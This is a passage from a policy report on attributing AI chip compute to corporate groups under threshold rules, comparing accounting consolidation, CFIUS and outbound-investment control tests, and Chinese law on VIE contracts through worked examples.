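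Meta chose remarketing, judging that decisions about future tenants and sales of individual properties would affect the venture's results most and that it did not have the power to make them. There is a reasonable case for this, because Meta can leave after four years while the bonds run for about 24. The investors' results could therefore depend heavily on what happens to the campus after Meta leaves.

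The case against it is also fairly strong. Meta manages the construction and the property, although as a service to the venture, and it will be the only tenant at first. If it renews every lease, nobody will need to find a new tenant until 2049. Its guarantee also covers some of the loss from a poor sale. McKenna reports in *Beyond the hype* that Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal* found some of Meta's assumptions implausible for a project so large and so closely tailored to one company's needs.

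EY, which is also Meta's auditor, accepted Meta's conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for parts of an audit that require especially difficult judgment. EY called the decision "especially challenging" to audit because it took judgment to identify the most important activities and decide who directs them. McKenna warns against reading this as a finding that the accounting is aggressive or wrong, but IFR's columnist calls the decision borderline and says another auditor might have required Meta to consolidate the venture.

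### Using compute without consolidating its owner

Whether Meta got the accounting right matters little for compute attribution, because Meta will have the use of the whole campus either way. If a rule attributed the campus's compute to whichever company consolidated the venture, a disputed judgment about future tenants could remove all of it from Meta's total.

The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, and does not appear to include AI chips. Meta will probably buy most of the chips itself, even though it doesn't own the buildings. The venture would then be a landlord, like GDS, and a rule that counted chips by their owner or user would correctly attribute those chips to Meta.

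Ordinary renting raises the same issue. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.67 billion of other commitments, mostly for cloud capacity from other companies and for its own servers, data centers and consumer hardware. Renting chips from a cloud company doesn't by itself require Meta to consolidate that company. Consolidation therefore works well for deciding which customers to group together, but poorly for identifying the customer a data center serves.

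The two questions can overlap when a joint venture is itself the customer. Suppose L's group sets up a venture, J, in which L owns 20 percent and an investment fund owns 80 percent. J rents 700 H100s from a provider and passes all of them on to S, which rents another 500 directly. T rents none. If L does not consolidate J, the provider would count two customers:

J: 700 × 15,840 = 11,088,000 TPP

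S: 500 × 15,840 = 7,920,000 TPP

Both are below 12,000,000, but S is using 19,008,000 TPP. The ownership test would miss the connection too, because 20 percent is well below half. The provider would have to ask who uses J's chips, as well as who controls J, to find it.

More ventures of this kind are likely. Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced one in May 2026, according to Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*. It plans to supply 500 megawatts of computing capacity from 2027, using Google-designed AI chips. Unlike Hyperion's owner, it will sell computing capacity, so its accounting treatment could affect a compute count more directly. In *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*, Iacone (2026) reports that companies have been sending the SEC's staff many questions about such deals. Iacone also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that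 large technology companies have announced more than $1 trillion in commitments, most of which are not on their balance sheets.

These companies arrange their ventures mainly for financial reasons. But if a compute threshold depended on consolidation, a group that wanted to stay below it would have a new reason to use the same methods.

### Groups without a common set of accounts

Private companies often don't have to publish their accounts. MiniMax, for example, ended its VIE contracts before it listed in Hong Kong, so a provider couldn't have found them in a listed company's annual report while they were in force. A provider could ask a large private customer for its consolidated accounts, as a bank might before making a loan. But the accounts might be unaudited, and a customer could leave out a connection it wanted to hide.

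US rules may allow even honest accounts to be incomplete. BDO (2019), a guide from another accounting firm, refers to exemptions that FASB introduced in 2014 and 2018. The 2018 exemption lets a private company choose not to apply the VIE test to entities under common control with it. If L were private and A controlled both L and V, L might be able to leave V out of its accounts.

Consolidation also misses companies linked only through an individual founder, because a person who controls two companies doesn't publish consolidated accounts. The two licensed companies that MiniMax's founder controls, for example, are outside MiniMax's group. A founder who had a listed AI company and a separate private one could rent a large amount of compute through each, and no set of accounts would add them together. If the founder had a majority of the votes in both, a simple voting test would reveal the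 link.

Investment funds can leave a similar gap because they generally record their investments at market value and don't consolidate the businesses they own. If a fund owned majority stakes in two AI companies, its accounts could show two investments without combining the companies' assets or compute.

Suppose two unrelated AI developers each own half of a data-center company, K, and must agree on every important decision. Neither has power alone, so neither consolidates K under US or international rules. If the developers were related, the US rules could require one of them to consolidate K. BDO's *Control and Consolidation Under ASC 810* includes a separate check for related parties that share power, partly to prevent a group from dividing control among its own members.

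An ownership test with a 50 percent threshold would link K to both developers, so a compute rule that replaced ownership with consolidation would lose that link. A rule that used both tests would keep it, but its drafters would have to decide whether to count K's chips in full toward each developer or divide them between the two.

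## Control in foreign-investment rules

Officials who screen foreign investment ask whether a foreign buyer could decide what a business does with its technology, whereas accountants ask which company must report another's results. The officials' definition of control therefore covers contracts, proxies and informal understandings, and it applies even when nobody publishes accounts.

### The CFIUS definition

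The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Many of its cases depend on whether a foreign buyer would gain control of the business. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity".

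The power can be direct or indirect. In the running example, the listed parent L has no contract with the Chinese VIE V, but its subsidiary W does, so L holds the power indirectly through W.

The power also counts "whether or not exercised". Even if W's representative voted for ten years as the nominee shareholders A and B wished, W would have control throughout, because its representative could vote differently at any time. This suits a compute rule, since a threshold is meant to show how much computing power one management could use, however it currently uses the chips.

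A foreign buyer can have control through a majority of the votes or a "dominant minority", a block smaller than half that still prevails. The definition also lists board seats, proxy voting, special shares, contractual arrangements, and formal or informal arrangements to act in concert. It ends with "other means", so it also covers new kinds of legal documents.

The regulation then lists ten kinds of important matters, including selling or pledging the main assets, merging or dissolving the company, and moving or closing its research facilities. The list also covers major spending, the budget, new lines of business, significant contracts, the treatment of confidential technical information, and the appointment of senior managers. Similar matters count even if they are not listed.

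Renting a lot of compute would usually fall under at least two of these. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a year's use of 500 costs:

500 × 8,760 × $2 = $8.76 million

For most start-ups that is both a major expenditure and a significant contract.

### The regulation's examples

CFIUS sets no percentage above which control begins. Eight examples in the regulation show how it weighs small holdings and special rights.

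| Holding | Other facts | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| Five foreign investors with 10 percent of the votes each | They vote as a block under an informal arrangement | Yes, together |
| The same five investors | They have no arrangement to act together | No |
| A private equity fund with 7 percent | It can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| An investor with 9 percent | It has vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
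| An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats | It has only standard minority protections | No |
| An investor with 20 percent | It has irrevocably agreed to be passive, and keeps two minority protections | No |
| A general partner with 2 percent | It alone decides all important matters | Yes, alone |
| The same general partner, and two limited partners with 49 percent each | The limited partners can veto major investments and choose directors of the companies the fund owns | Yes, all three |

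An investor with 7 percent can thus have control while one with 20 percent does not. The five investors in the first two rows hold the same shares in both cases, which differ only by an informal understanding. An exporter could not distinguish the two cases by reading a share register.

The minority protections in the table come from a list of six rights that protect the value of an investment but do not by themselves give control. A minority investor can block the sale of substantially all of the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy. It can stop the company from making contracts with the majority investors or guaranteeing their debts. It can also buy enough new shares to keep its percentage, block changes to the rights of its own class of shares, and block amendments to the company's founding documents on any of these points. CFIUS decides case by case whether other minority protections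 give control.

### The running example under the CFIUS test

W's voting proxies over V easily meet the definition of control. L therefore controls V's Malaysian subsidiary T as well as its own Singapore subsidiary S, and a provider would count T and S as one customer, as it would under the accounting test.

It is less clear whether A's 60 percent stake in V gives it control. A majority of the votes ordinarily gives control whether or not the owner uses it, but A has irrevocably given its votes to W. The example of the passive investor with 20 percent suggests that CFIUS would ask what A can still decide as V's shareholder, which is almost nothing. But A also holds 52 percent of the votes in L, so both L and A control V, and starting from either gives the same total for the group.

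The test also covers two arrangements that consolidation does not cover. It applies to individuals as well as companies, so it links businesses that have only a founder in common. When two AI developers each own half of a data-center company and must agree on every important decision, both have control, much like the three partners in the last row of the table.

CFIUS uses the same definition when it decides whether a buyer is foreign. Under an older text of that rule, which appears beside the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.214 Foreign government-controlled transaction* (2014), a foreign person includes any entity over which a foreigner's control is "exercised or exercisable". If N, the Singapore company whose sole shareholder is a group employee, were instead registered in Delaware and the employee were American, N would look American on paper, but CFIUS would treat it as foreign because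 W could exercise control over it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that CFIUS examines an investor's whole ownership chain even when the investor is incorporated in the United States.

### Vetoes and the problem of grouping too much

According to Pillsbury, the committee's approach to control is "functional" and "eschews bright lines". This helps catch hidden influence, but it would give odd results if a provider used it to add up a customer's chips.

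Suppose an investment firm holds 9 percent of each of eight unrelated AI start-ups and can veto the dismissal of their senior executives. Each start-up rents 110 H100s, or 1,742,400 TPP. Under the CFIUS examples the firm probably controls all eight, which makes them one group:

8 × 110 × 15,840 = 13,939,200 TPP

The total is above a threshold of 12,000,000, although the start-ups may compete with one another and the firm cannot make them work together. An investor with a veto can stop a decision but cannot use one start-up's chips to train another's model.

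CFIUS has good reason to count vetoes. A foreign investor that can block an executive's dismissal may gain influence over that executive, and a single American business is enough to create a security risk. If CFIUS includes a harmless investor, the main consequence is a review that ends in approval. But a compute provider that wrongly groups customers could put eight small companies through checks designed for a frontier laboratory, or drop them. A compute rule would do better to count only the power to make decisions happen, plus vetoes so broad that the other side cannot act without permission.

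### The outbound investment rule

CFIUS screens foreign investment in the United States. A newer American programme that restricts investment abroad is a closer precedent for compute, because private investors must decide for themselves, without an advance decision from the government, whether a foreign company counts as Chinese. That company is often an AI developer.

President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023, and the Treasury's regulations took effect on January 2, 2025. Americans and American companies must notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese semiconductors and AI, and may not make others, including in quantum technology. The restrictions apply to investments in a "covered foreign person". The definition, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in May 2025, has two main parts.

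One covers a Chinese person or company that does the sensitive work itself. A company is Chinese for this purpose if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, has its principal place of business there, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of its equity, its votes or its board's voting power. The principal place of business is the primary location where management "directs, controls, or coordinates" the company's activities. L is therefore Chinese despite its Cayman registration, because its managers run it from Beijing.

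The other part covers a parent that does none of the sensitive work but depends on a company that does. The parent must have a board seat at that company, a voting or equity interest in it, or "contractual power to direct or cause the direction of the management or policies" of the company. It must also get more than 50 percent of its revenue or net income from or through the company, or incur more than 50 percent of its capital or operating spending through it.

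The definition describes a VIE well, though it never uses the term. L holds, through W, a proxy over all of V's votes, which is a very clear case of contractual power to direct management.

### The 50 percent test with figures

Suppose L is purely a holding company and V develops AI models. One of V's models took more than 10²³ operations to train, enough to make an investment notifiable. At full theoretical speed, 500 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about 2.3 days. The table gives the group's results for a year, excluding tax, interest and payments within the group.

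| | Whole group | V and its subsidiary | V's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000 million | $700 million | 35% |
| Operating expenses | $1,700 million | $500 million | 29% |
| Net income | $300 million | $200 million | 67% |
| Capital expenditure | $800 million | $300 million | 37.5% |

L meets only the net income test, which is enough to make it a covered foreign person. An American who knowingly buys newly issued shares from L would have to notify the Treasury, unless an exception applied.

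Even this depends on how the investor treats the service fee. If V pays W $195 million, V's accounts show a profit of $5 million, or 1.7 percent of the group's. On the better reading, the $200 million counts, because the regulation covers income that L derives "from or through" V, and the fee is income that W takes out of V. But an investor who looked only at V's accounts could conclude that L was outside the rule.

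The answer can also change without any change in V. If L's other businesses earn $120 million more the next year, the group's net income rises to $420 million and V's share falls to 47.6 percent. L then passes none of the four tests, assuming the other ratios stay below half. W still has the proxies, and V can still train the same models on the same chips.

A large platform would probably seldom meet the financial test through its VIEs alone. Alibaba's major VIEs, for example, earn only about 12 percent of the group's outside revenue. Its ordinary subsidiaries in China could take the group over the 50 percent threshold if they did covered work, and a parent that develops AI itself meets the definition without this part.

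The ratio makes sense for an investment rule because an American who buys shares in a large conglomerate puts little money into its small AI unit, so the Treasury has less reason to restrict the purchase. That is no reason to leave V out of a compute count when V is small relative to L. If the same managers can direct 500 chips through V and 500 through S, they have 1,000 chips, regardless of how much the group earns from selling groceries.

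### Options, pledges and indirect stakes

The outbound rule also treats two of the VIE contracts, the call option and the share pledge, differently, and a compute rule could copy this distinction. A right to acquire equity, such as a call option, is a "contingent equity interest", and an American who obtains one in a covered foreign person has made a covered transaction. A loan secured by shares does not count as an acquisition of equity, but taking possession of the shares after a default does, with exceptions for older pledges and for lenders who did not know whose shares they were taking. However, the Treasury drew this distinction to define an investment, and holding an option doesn't make the holder a company's parent.

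The outbound rule traces votes through several companies in a way that avoids one of the gaps in sanctions law. If an investor holds more than 50 percent of the votes in an intermediate company, the rule credits the investor with all of that company's votes in the next one. Otherwise, it credits the investor with a proportionate share. In the earlier sanctions example, OFAC's method ignored P's 60 percent stake in Q because X owned only 49 percent of P. If X were an American company and each share carried one vote, the outbound rule would credit X with 49 percent of P's stake, or 29.4 percent, and add it to X's own 40 percent. With 69.4 percent of the votes, X would be Q's parent and would have to take all reasonable steps to stop Q from making prohibited investments.

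The Treasury Department (2024) used a majority of votes, rather than contractual power, to define which foreign companies count as an American investor's own. It wanted a bright line that investors could easily apply, and it argued that a parent with more than half the votes could reasonably be expected to influence a subsidiary's compliance. The regulation therefore has two tests of corporate connection, a simple one for the investor's own group and a broader one for companies the investor may know little about. The broader test may be harder to check for those companies, but certainty matters more within the group because the investor is legally responsible for what its own subsidiaries do.

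The rules cover an investment only if the investor knew the relevant facts or had reason to know them. The Treasury considers whether the investor made a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", including whether it sought the information and contractual assurances that ordinary due diligence should produce. If the investor did this and still did not learn of V's contracts, the investment would not be covered. If it actually learned of them later, it would have to notify the Treasury. For financial evidence, the order of preference is audited accounts, unaudited accounts, an independent appraisal, and then a good-faith estimate.

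The law firm Covington warned clients in *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024) that deciding whether a company is covered would sometimes be "challenging and time consuming".

### The defense act for fiscal 2026

Congress changed the test in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law as part of the annual defense act and gave the programme a statutory basis. Its provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*.

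The act drops the 50 percent financial test, as Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) explains. The definition instead covers entities "subject to the direction or control" of China, of Chinese entities or of senior Chinese political figures. Congress left the Treasury to define "direction" and "control", according to Sidley Austin's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026).

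The old financial test is applied upward through contracts, from a company doing sensitive work in China to a parent that directs it and depends on it, so it leads from V to L. The new wording is applied downward, from a Chinese person to whatever that person directs, so it leads from W to N. Under the old text, Chinese government control by contract was enough to make a company Chinese, but private Chinese control by contract was not expressly enough. An investor could argue that N, with a Singaporean registered owner and an office in Singapore, wasn't Chinese. The new wording makes that argument much harder.

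The law firms disagree somewhat about whether the change makes compliance easier. Baker McKenzie expects less work for investors, while Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) counts the direction-or-control wording among the act's most meaningful practical changes because it adds companies to the definition. Both can be right. Investors will no longer have to do the tedious work of calculating four ratios for every parent company. But those ratios come from accounts that a company can hand over, whereas the company may not want to disclose a private proxy over a Singapore company.

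The Treasury published its proposal to implement the act on October 22, 2026. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that the proposal would cover a company whose management a Chinese person can direct "through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". The proposal would also widen "principal place of business" to include where a company conducts its main business activities, wherever its formal headquarters are. Rhodium connects this change to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an American venture firm's investment in Manus. If a founder and a few colleagues move to Singapore while most of the engineers stay in China, the current definition might place the company in Singapore, while the proposed one would probably place it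 in China.

L's position is less certain. L is run from Beijing, so it is Chinese under any of these definitions, but in the example it does no AI work of its own. Without the financial test, an investment in L might fall outside the rules unless the Treasury treats V's work as L's. Baker McKenzie says it is uncertain how the Treasury will implement the change.

The proposal would also drop the compute thresholds and prohibit covered investments in AI systems of any size. Without a threshold, nobody applying the investment rule would need to add up two companies' compute, and only the country question would remain. Rhodium thinks it is worth watching whether BIS does the same with its AI export controls.

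The Treasury is taking comments on the proposed rule until December 7, 2026, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The existing rule remains in effect in the meantime, and the act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### The same contracts in Chinese law

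Chinese regulators have also had to decide whether a contract can give one company control of another. Their answers differ by field, partly because treating a VIE as foreign-controlled would put it in breach of the ownership caps it exists to get around.

In January 2015 China's commerce ministry published a draft Foreign Investment Law that defined control to include the power to exert decisive influence over a company's operations, finances, staff or technology through contracts, trusts or other means. Under this definition, V would have been under foreign control, because L is a Cayman company and directs V through W's contracts. The ownership caps would then have applied to V as if L held its shares.

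Under the draft, L's treatment also depended on its "actual controller". A foreign-registered company under Chinese control could apply to be treated as a Chinese investor. A is a Chinese citizen with 52 percent of the votes in L, so L would have had a good case, and V could have continued. A group with the same contracts but no controlling Chinese shareholder would have been in serious difficulty. The ministry suggested several ways of handling existing VIEs, from letting them declare that Chinese investors controlled them to requiring them to apply for permission.

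This test used control to answer both the grouping question and the country question. It would have joined V to L through the contracts, then assigned the whole group to the country of whoever controlled L. Such a test can depend heavily on the last link, here A's control of L. If A sold shares and fell to 45 percent of the votes, officials would have to decide whether A still controlled L, and their decision could determine whether V's business was legal.

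The ministry's draft never became law. China's Foreign Investment Law, adopted in March 2019 and in force since January 2020, leaves out contractual control. It covers foreigners who set up companies, acquire shares or invest in new projects, and any other kinds of investment specified by laws or the State Council (China's cabinet). The law neither approves nor forbids VIE contracts, but the last category could let the government include them later.

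Security-review rules from 2011 barred foreign buyers from using contractual control, nominee shareholdings or trusts, among other methods, to avoid a review of a takeover. The measures in force since January 2021 don't name VIEs, but they cover foreign investors who obtain "actual control" of companies in sensitive fields, including important internet services. Actual control can come from half the shares, from a smaller stake with significant influence over votes, or from other circumstances that give significant influence over decisions, staff, finances or technology. W's contracts clearly fit the last of these. A full review can take 15 working days to open, 30 for the general stage and 60 for a special stage, or about five months in total, and officials can extend the special stage.

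China's merger rules are the closest parallel to counting compute. Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, a company can acquire control of another by contract. Companies must report a merger if their sales exceed set thresholds, and each company's sales include those of the businesses it controls or shares a controller with. Since 2024, one condition has been that at least two of the parties each have more than 800 million yuan of annual sales in China. If W had 300 million yuan of outside sales and V had 700 million, neither would meet that condition alone, but the group's combined 1 billion would. A compute rule would add up a group's TPP for the same reason that officials add up its sales.

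For years, companies with VIEs seldom reported their mergers to regulators, who were reluctant to accept the filings because clearing one might have seemed to endorse the structure. But in 2012 the commerce ministry let Walmart take control of the online grocer Yihaodian only on condition that Walmart did not use a VIE to enter Yihaodian's licensed telecom business. The competition regulator first cleared a merger involving a VIE without conditions in July 2020.

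On December 14, 2020, the regulator fined three companies 500,000 yuan each for failing to report acquisitions. One was an Alibaba investment company that had bought into the department-store group Intime. The others were China Literature, a Tencent subsidiary that had bought a film and television producer, and the parcel-locker company Hive Box. The fines were the maximum at the time but tiny for companies of this size. The regulator found no harm to competition.

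The fines show that a group could no longer treat its VIE as a reason not to report a deal. They don't establish that VIE contracts amount to control, because the three deals were purchases of shares. In February 2021, guidelines for internet platforms confirmed that mergers involving VIEs fall under merger review.

The securities regulator uses a different test of nationality. Under its 2023 rules, an offering by a foreign-registered company counts as an overseas listing of a Chinese business if two conditions hold. First, Chinese companies account for more than half of the group's revenue, profit, total assets or net assets. Second, the group's main activities or main place of business are in China, or most of its senior managers are Chinese citizens or live there. If most of its business were in China, L, a Cayman company, would therefore be treated as Chinese when it sold shares in New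 York, even though it would be treated as foreign when it applied for a telecom licence.

That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since each regulator has its own purpose. But a provider can't settle which country a customer belongs to by checking how China classifies it.

### What a compute rule could borrow

The CFIUS list of means of control would apply to compute almost unchanged. Proxies, contracts, board rights and agreements to act in concert can all give one management the use of another company's chips, and it makes sense to count that power even before anyone uses it. The list of important matters would need trimming, because the rights to approve a company's budget, sign its cloud contracts, choose its research projects and appoint the people who run them are much better evidence of control over its computing than the right to decide whether it merges.

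The discretion behind the CFIUS test is harder to transfer to compute attribution. The committee handles a few hundred filings a year. It has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation, and it can subpoena documents. A buyer that wants approval also has a strong incentive to hand over its contracts. With help from lawyers and intelligence agencies, CFIUS can then decide whether a 9 percent holding with unusual vetoes amounts to control.

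A cloud provider has the customer's name, payment method and answers on a form. It can refuse service to a customer that won't produce a contract, but it has no power over a nominee shareholder or a parent in another country. It may also have to decide the same day. Private parties do make the judgment in the outbound programme, but it involves far fewer decisions than a cloud business. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or roughly five a month. Investors must also check many deals that they never report to the Treasury, but even a small investment usually involves lawyers and weeks of negotiation.

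These differences are a reason to give the provider a smaller role in the decision. In merger control, companies report who belongs to their group, and the regulator can punish them if they leave someone out. Large compute customers could likewise declare every company that they control or that controls them, by contract or otherwise. The provider would check the declaration against public filings and its own customer list. If a customer lied convincingly, the customer would be held responsible, and the outbound rule's standard of reasonable inquiry would protect a provider that had asked sensible questions.

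An official would still have to decide hard cases. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders learn little from its earlier decisions. The COINS Act provides for advisory opinions, some of which the Treasury would publish in anonymized form, according to Covington. Under a similar process for compute, one provider could ask how to treat a typical set of VIE contracts, and every provider could read the answer. This would help less with unusual arrangements like N's, where the difficulty is learning that the contract exists.

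The outbound rule also contains an alternative to grouping customers by control, because its training threshold applies to a model rather than a company. If a developer builds a system from several smaller models, Treasury Department guidance requires it to add together the computing power that went into each. If S trains one half of a system and T the other, the system's total includes both halves whether or not S and T belong to the same group. A regulator that could inspect the developer's records could therefore avoid the grouping question. Providers normally can't see what their customers train, so they would still have to count by customer.

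CFIUS usually examines one transaction and asks who will have control after it closes, whereas a provider has to keep its totals correct for as long as the customer rents chips. If T signs up in January as an independent company and its owners give W their voting proxies in March, T's bill and share register will look the same in April. The provider would add T's 500 chips to the group's total only if T had to report the change or the provider checked again later.

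## How firm contractual control is, and who holds it

In the running example, L's subsidiary W has contracts that let it direct the Chinese VIE V, which owns the Malaysian company T. A control test therefore counts T's chips toward L, the listed parent. But these contracts may be unenforceable in Chinese courts. If so, V's registered shareholders, A and B, could ignore W, and a provider might be right to treat T and L's Singapore subsidiary S as two customers, as the share register suggests.

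### Why the contracts might be void

China limits foreign ownership in V's industry, and the contracts give a foreign-owned company much of what ownership would give it. Chinese law voids a contract that breaks a mandatory rule in a statute or a State Council regulation. Until 2021 it also voided contracts that concealed an illegal purpose behind a lawful form, and critics thought VIE contracts did this.

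Fried and Kamar (2021), in *Alibaba*, a study of who controls that company, call the arrangement legally fragile. They point out that Alibaba's Chinese law firm, in its opinion for the 2014 New York listing, stated that the individual contracts did not violate Chinese law but gave no such opinion on the contracts taken together.

Defenders of VIEs prefer to assess each contract separately. Han Kun Law Offices' *Legal Analysis on Recent Rulings related to VIE Structure* (2013) argues that Chinese law lets shareholders authorise someone else to exercise their rights and lets one company pay another for services. Han Kun often advises companies that list abroad, so it has an interest in whether the contracts are valid.

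Even a valid contract may be slow to enforce. If a nominee refuses to vote as instructed and keeps the VIE's licence and company seal, the WFOE's only remedy may be a lawsuit.

### What courts and regulators have decided

The Chinachem case, one such lawsuit, lasted 12 years. In 1995 Chinachem, a Hong Kong investor, lent a mainland company the money to buy shares in Minsheng Bank on its behalf. The company agreed to vote as Chinachem instructed, and the interest on the loans equalled the dividends. The two then went to court over the shares, which Mondaq puts at 6.5 percent of the bank. In late 2012 the Supreme People's Court held the agreements invalid because they evaded the limits on foreign investment in finance and concealed an illegal purpose.

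Han Kun distinguishes Chinachem's arrangement from a typical VIE. Chinachem's agreements stated outright that the mainland company held the shares for Chinachem, whereas VIE contracts treat the nominees as real owners who grant their rights to the WFOE. The difference is partly one of wording, and a court that cared about purpose could disregard it. China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, has probably weakened the ruling more. It dropped the rule on concealed purposes, though it still voids contracts that break mandatory rules.

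In two awards in 2010 and 2011, a Shanghai tribunal of the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission held an online game company's ordinary VIE contracts void, according to a press account that Han Kun summarises. Online games were a special case, because a notice from three government agencies expressly barred foreigners from controlling game operators by contract. Arbitral awards are also confidential and bind only the parties.

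Officials have sometimes intervened in VIE arrangements without a court ruling. In March 2011 Buddha Steel, an American shell company, announced the end of its VIE contracts with a steelmaker in Hebei province after local authorities advised that the contracts conflicted with policy on foreign investment.

Investors have also won in court. In 2014 the Fuzhou Intermediate People's Court enforced Hong Kong arbitral awards in favour of the investor Starr, in a case heard on October 9 (Liu, Zhang et al., 2014). The losing side argued that enforcement would harm the public interest. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Chinese Court Enforces HKIAC Awards Despite Alleged Violations of PRC Regulations*, the court replied that enforcement would encourage people to keep their agreements, and that breaking certain rules on VIEs did not necessarily harm the public.

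The Supreme People's Court came closest to addressing the main question in its 2016 Ambow decision. Ambow, the VIE of a Cayman Islands education company, had agreed in 2009 to buy 70 percent of two schools in Changsha. The seller later tried to void the sale, arguing that foreigners controlled Ambow and could not own such schools.

The court upheld the sale. It treated Ambow as a Chinese company because both its shareholders were Chinese residents, and held that they remained shareholders even though they had given the WFOE a proxy. Most of the prohibitions the seller cited came from ministries, whose rules can't void a contract by themselves. One came from the State Council, and on that one the court deferred to the education ministry, which did not regard contractual control as direct involvement in running a school.

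Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the market took this decision as a good sign for VIEs. Pillsbury reads it more narrowly, and the judgment supports Pillsbury. Neither side disputed the VIE contracts, so the court expressly declined to decide whether they were valid. Ministry rules can also matter indirectly. In an insurance case discussed by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2018), the same court invalidated a nominee shareholding agreement on public interest grounds, not simply because it broke the regulator's rules.

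Since 2023 the securities regulator has probably affected VIEs more than the courts have. Its rules of February 17, 2023, required companies with offshore parents to get clearance before listing abroad. For companies with VIEs, the average wait rose from 283 days in 2024 to 390 in the first half of 2025 (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, *Private Equity 2025*, 2025).

In November 2026 the regulator went further and told law firms, in confidential guidance, that offshore-registered companies founded after the 2023 rules must move their registration to China before they list abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters report. The guidance concerns who may raise money and doesn't void the contracts of groups that have already listed.

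The legal scholars Robin Hui Huang, Youlu Yi and Sunny Xiyuan Li describe China's policy on VIEs as strategic ambiguity, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure* (2026). They expect the ambiguity to last but consider the uncertainty smaller than some commentators claim. Their view seems fair, since the Supreme People's Court has twice come close to the question of legality without ruling on a typical set of VIE contracts, and China has let most VIEs operate for a quarter of a century.

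### Alipay and T2CN

The best-known defection was that of Alipay, Alibaba's online payment service. By 2011 it belonged to a VIE of which Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, owned 80 percent. The central bank was about to license payment companies, and asked Alipay by fax whether it had a VIE arrangement with any foreign investor. Ma then ended the contracts without waiting for a ruling, and Alipay left the group.

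Jack Ma transferred Alipay without the board's approval and over shareholders' objections, according to Caixin's *Getting to the Bottom of the Alipay Dispute* (2011). Yahoo, which owned 43 percent of Alibaba, complained that it didn't learn until March 2011 that Alipay's ownership had changed in August 2010. Ma replied that the board and the shareholders were "fully aware" of the transfer, as AFP's *Alibaba head rejects Yahoo! protest over pay unit* (2011) reports. His reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because they could have known about the transfer without approving it.

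Whether Ma had to transfer Alipay to his own company is also disputed. Clark, in *Excerpt from “Alibaba”*, notes that the central bank's rules did not exclude foreign ownership and that Tencent's payment service got a licence despite its foreign investors. Ma's defenders answer that he could not expect the same leniency for Alipay because it was so dominant. Ma's company paid about $50 million for the business, which some analysts valued at $1 billion or more. Alibaba's shareholders settled within about three months of the news, in return for a share of Alipay's profits or future value. Fried and Kamar cite an estimate that the settlement cut the value of Yahoo's stake in Alipay by more than 60 percent.

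For compute attribution, the order of events matters more than who was right. If Yahoo's dates are correct, Ma's company held Alipay's shares from August 2010, while Alibaba kept control by contract until early 2011. An ownership test would have moved Alipay out of the group in August 2010, and a control test would have done so in early 2011. A provider that relied on public filings would have learned of either change only in May 2011, when Yahoo told its investors.

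GigaMedia, a games company listed on Nasdaq, lost control of its VIE, T2CN. A T2CN executive learned that GigaMedia's shareholders wanted to remove him, so he seized T2CN's business licence and financial documents and paralysed the business. GigaMedia settled with him and sold the WFOE. Fried and Kamar think GigaMedia feared that a court would void the contracts. They also connect the Shanghai awards to GigaMedia, which is hard to reconcile with their account that the company avoided litigation.

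Few founders are known to have broken away like this, although about 200 Chinese companies listed in the United States used VIEs in 2017. More founders may have done so, because disputes in private companies may never become public.

### Who directs the compute now

A compute threshold is meant to identify who can use the chips today. The way a court would be expected to rule in a future dispute matters only so far as it changes what people do now. If V's directors follow W's instructions, approve the budget W wants and let W's engineers choose what to train, L's management can use V's chips, even if every contract is void.

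Chinese authorities have treated the legality of VIE contracts separately from the question of who holds control. In the Ambow case, the Supreme People's Court left the contracts' validity open but urged the education ministry to watch for de facto foreign control of schools. Han Kun points out that when competition officials restricted Walmart's use of Yihaodian's VIE in 2012, they drew no conclusion about whether the VIE was lawful.

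Nominees also have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on a court, such as their jobs and their shares in the listed parent. The VIE may also depend on the parent for money and software.

The objection does reveal a problem with the wording of some control tests. CFIUS counts power "whether or not exercised", which works well when the power is secure. But if the proxies are void and the nominees have stopped obeying, W has no power left to exercise. A compute rule could presume that signed contracts give control, and let the parties rebut that presumption by showing that the nominees no longer follow the contracts.

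### When the founder breaks away

As long as A has 52 percent of the votes in L, A has little reason to defect, because A would be breaking away from a company A already controls. Suppose instead that A has sold most of A's shares in L, and L's other shareholders dismiss A as chief executive on March 1. On March 10 A and B tell W that they no longer recognise the proxies. A takes V's seal and licence, and V's directors side with A.

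S and T each rent 500 H100s, which amount to 7,920,000 TPP. Until March 10 they were one customer with 15,840,000 TPP, above the threshold of 12,000,000. After that, L has the use of S's chips and A has the use of T's, so there are two customers, each below the threshold. This is correct if L really can't use T's chips, even if L would win in court three years later.

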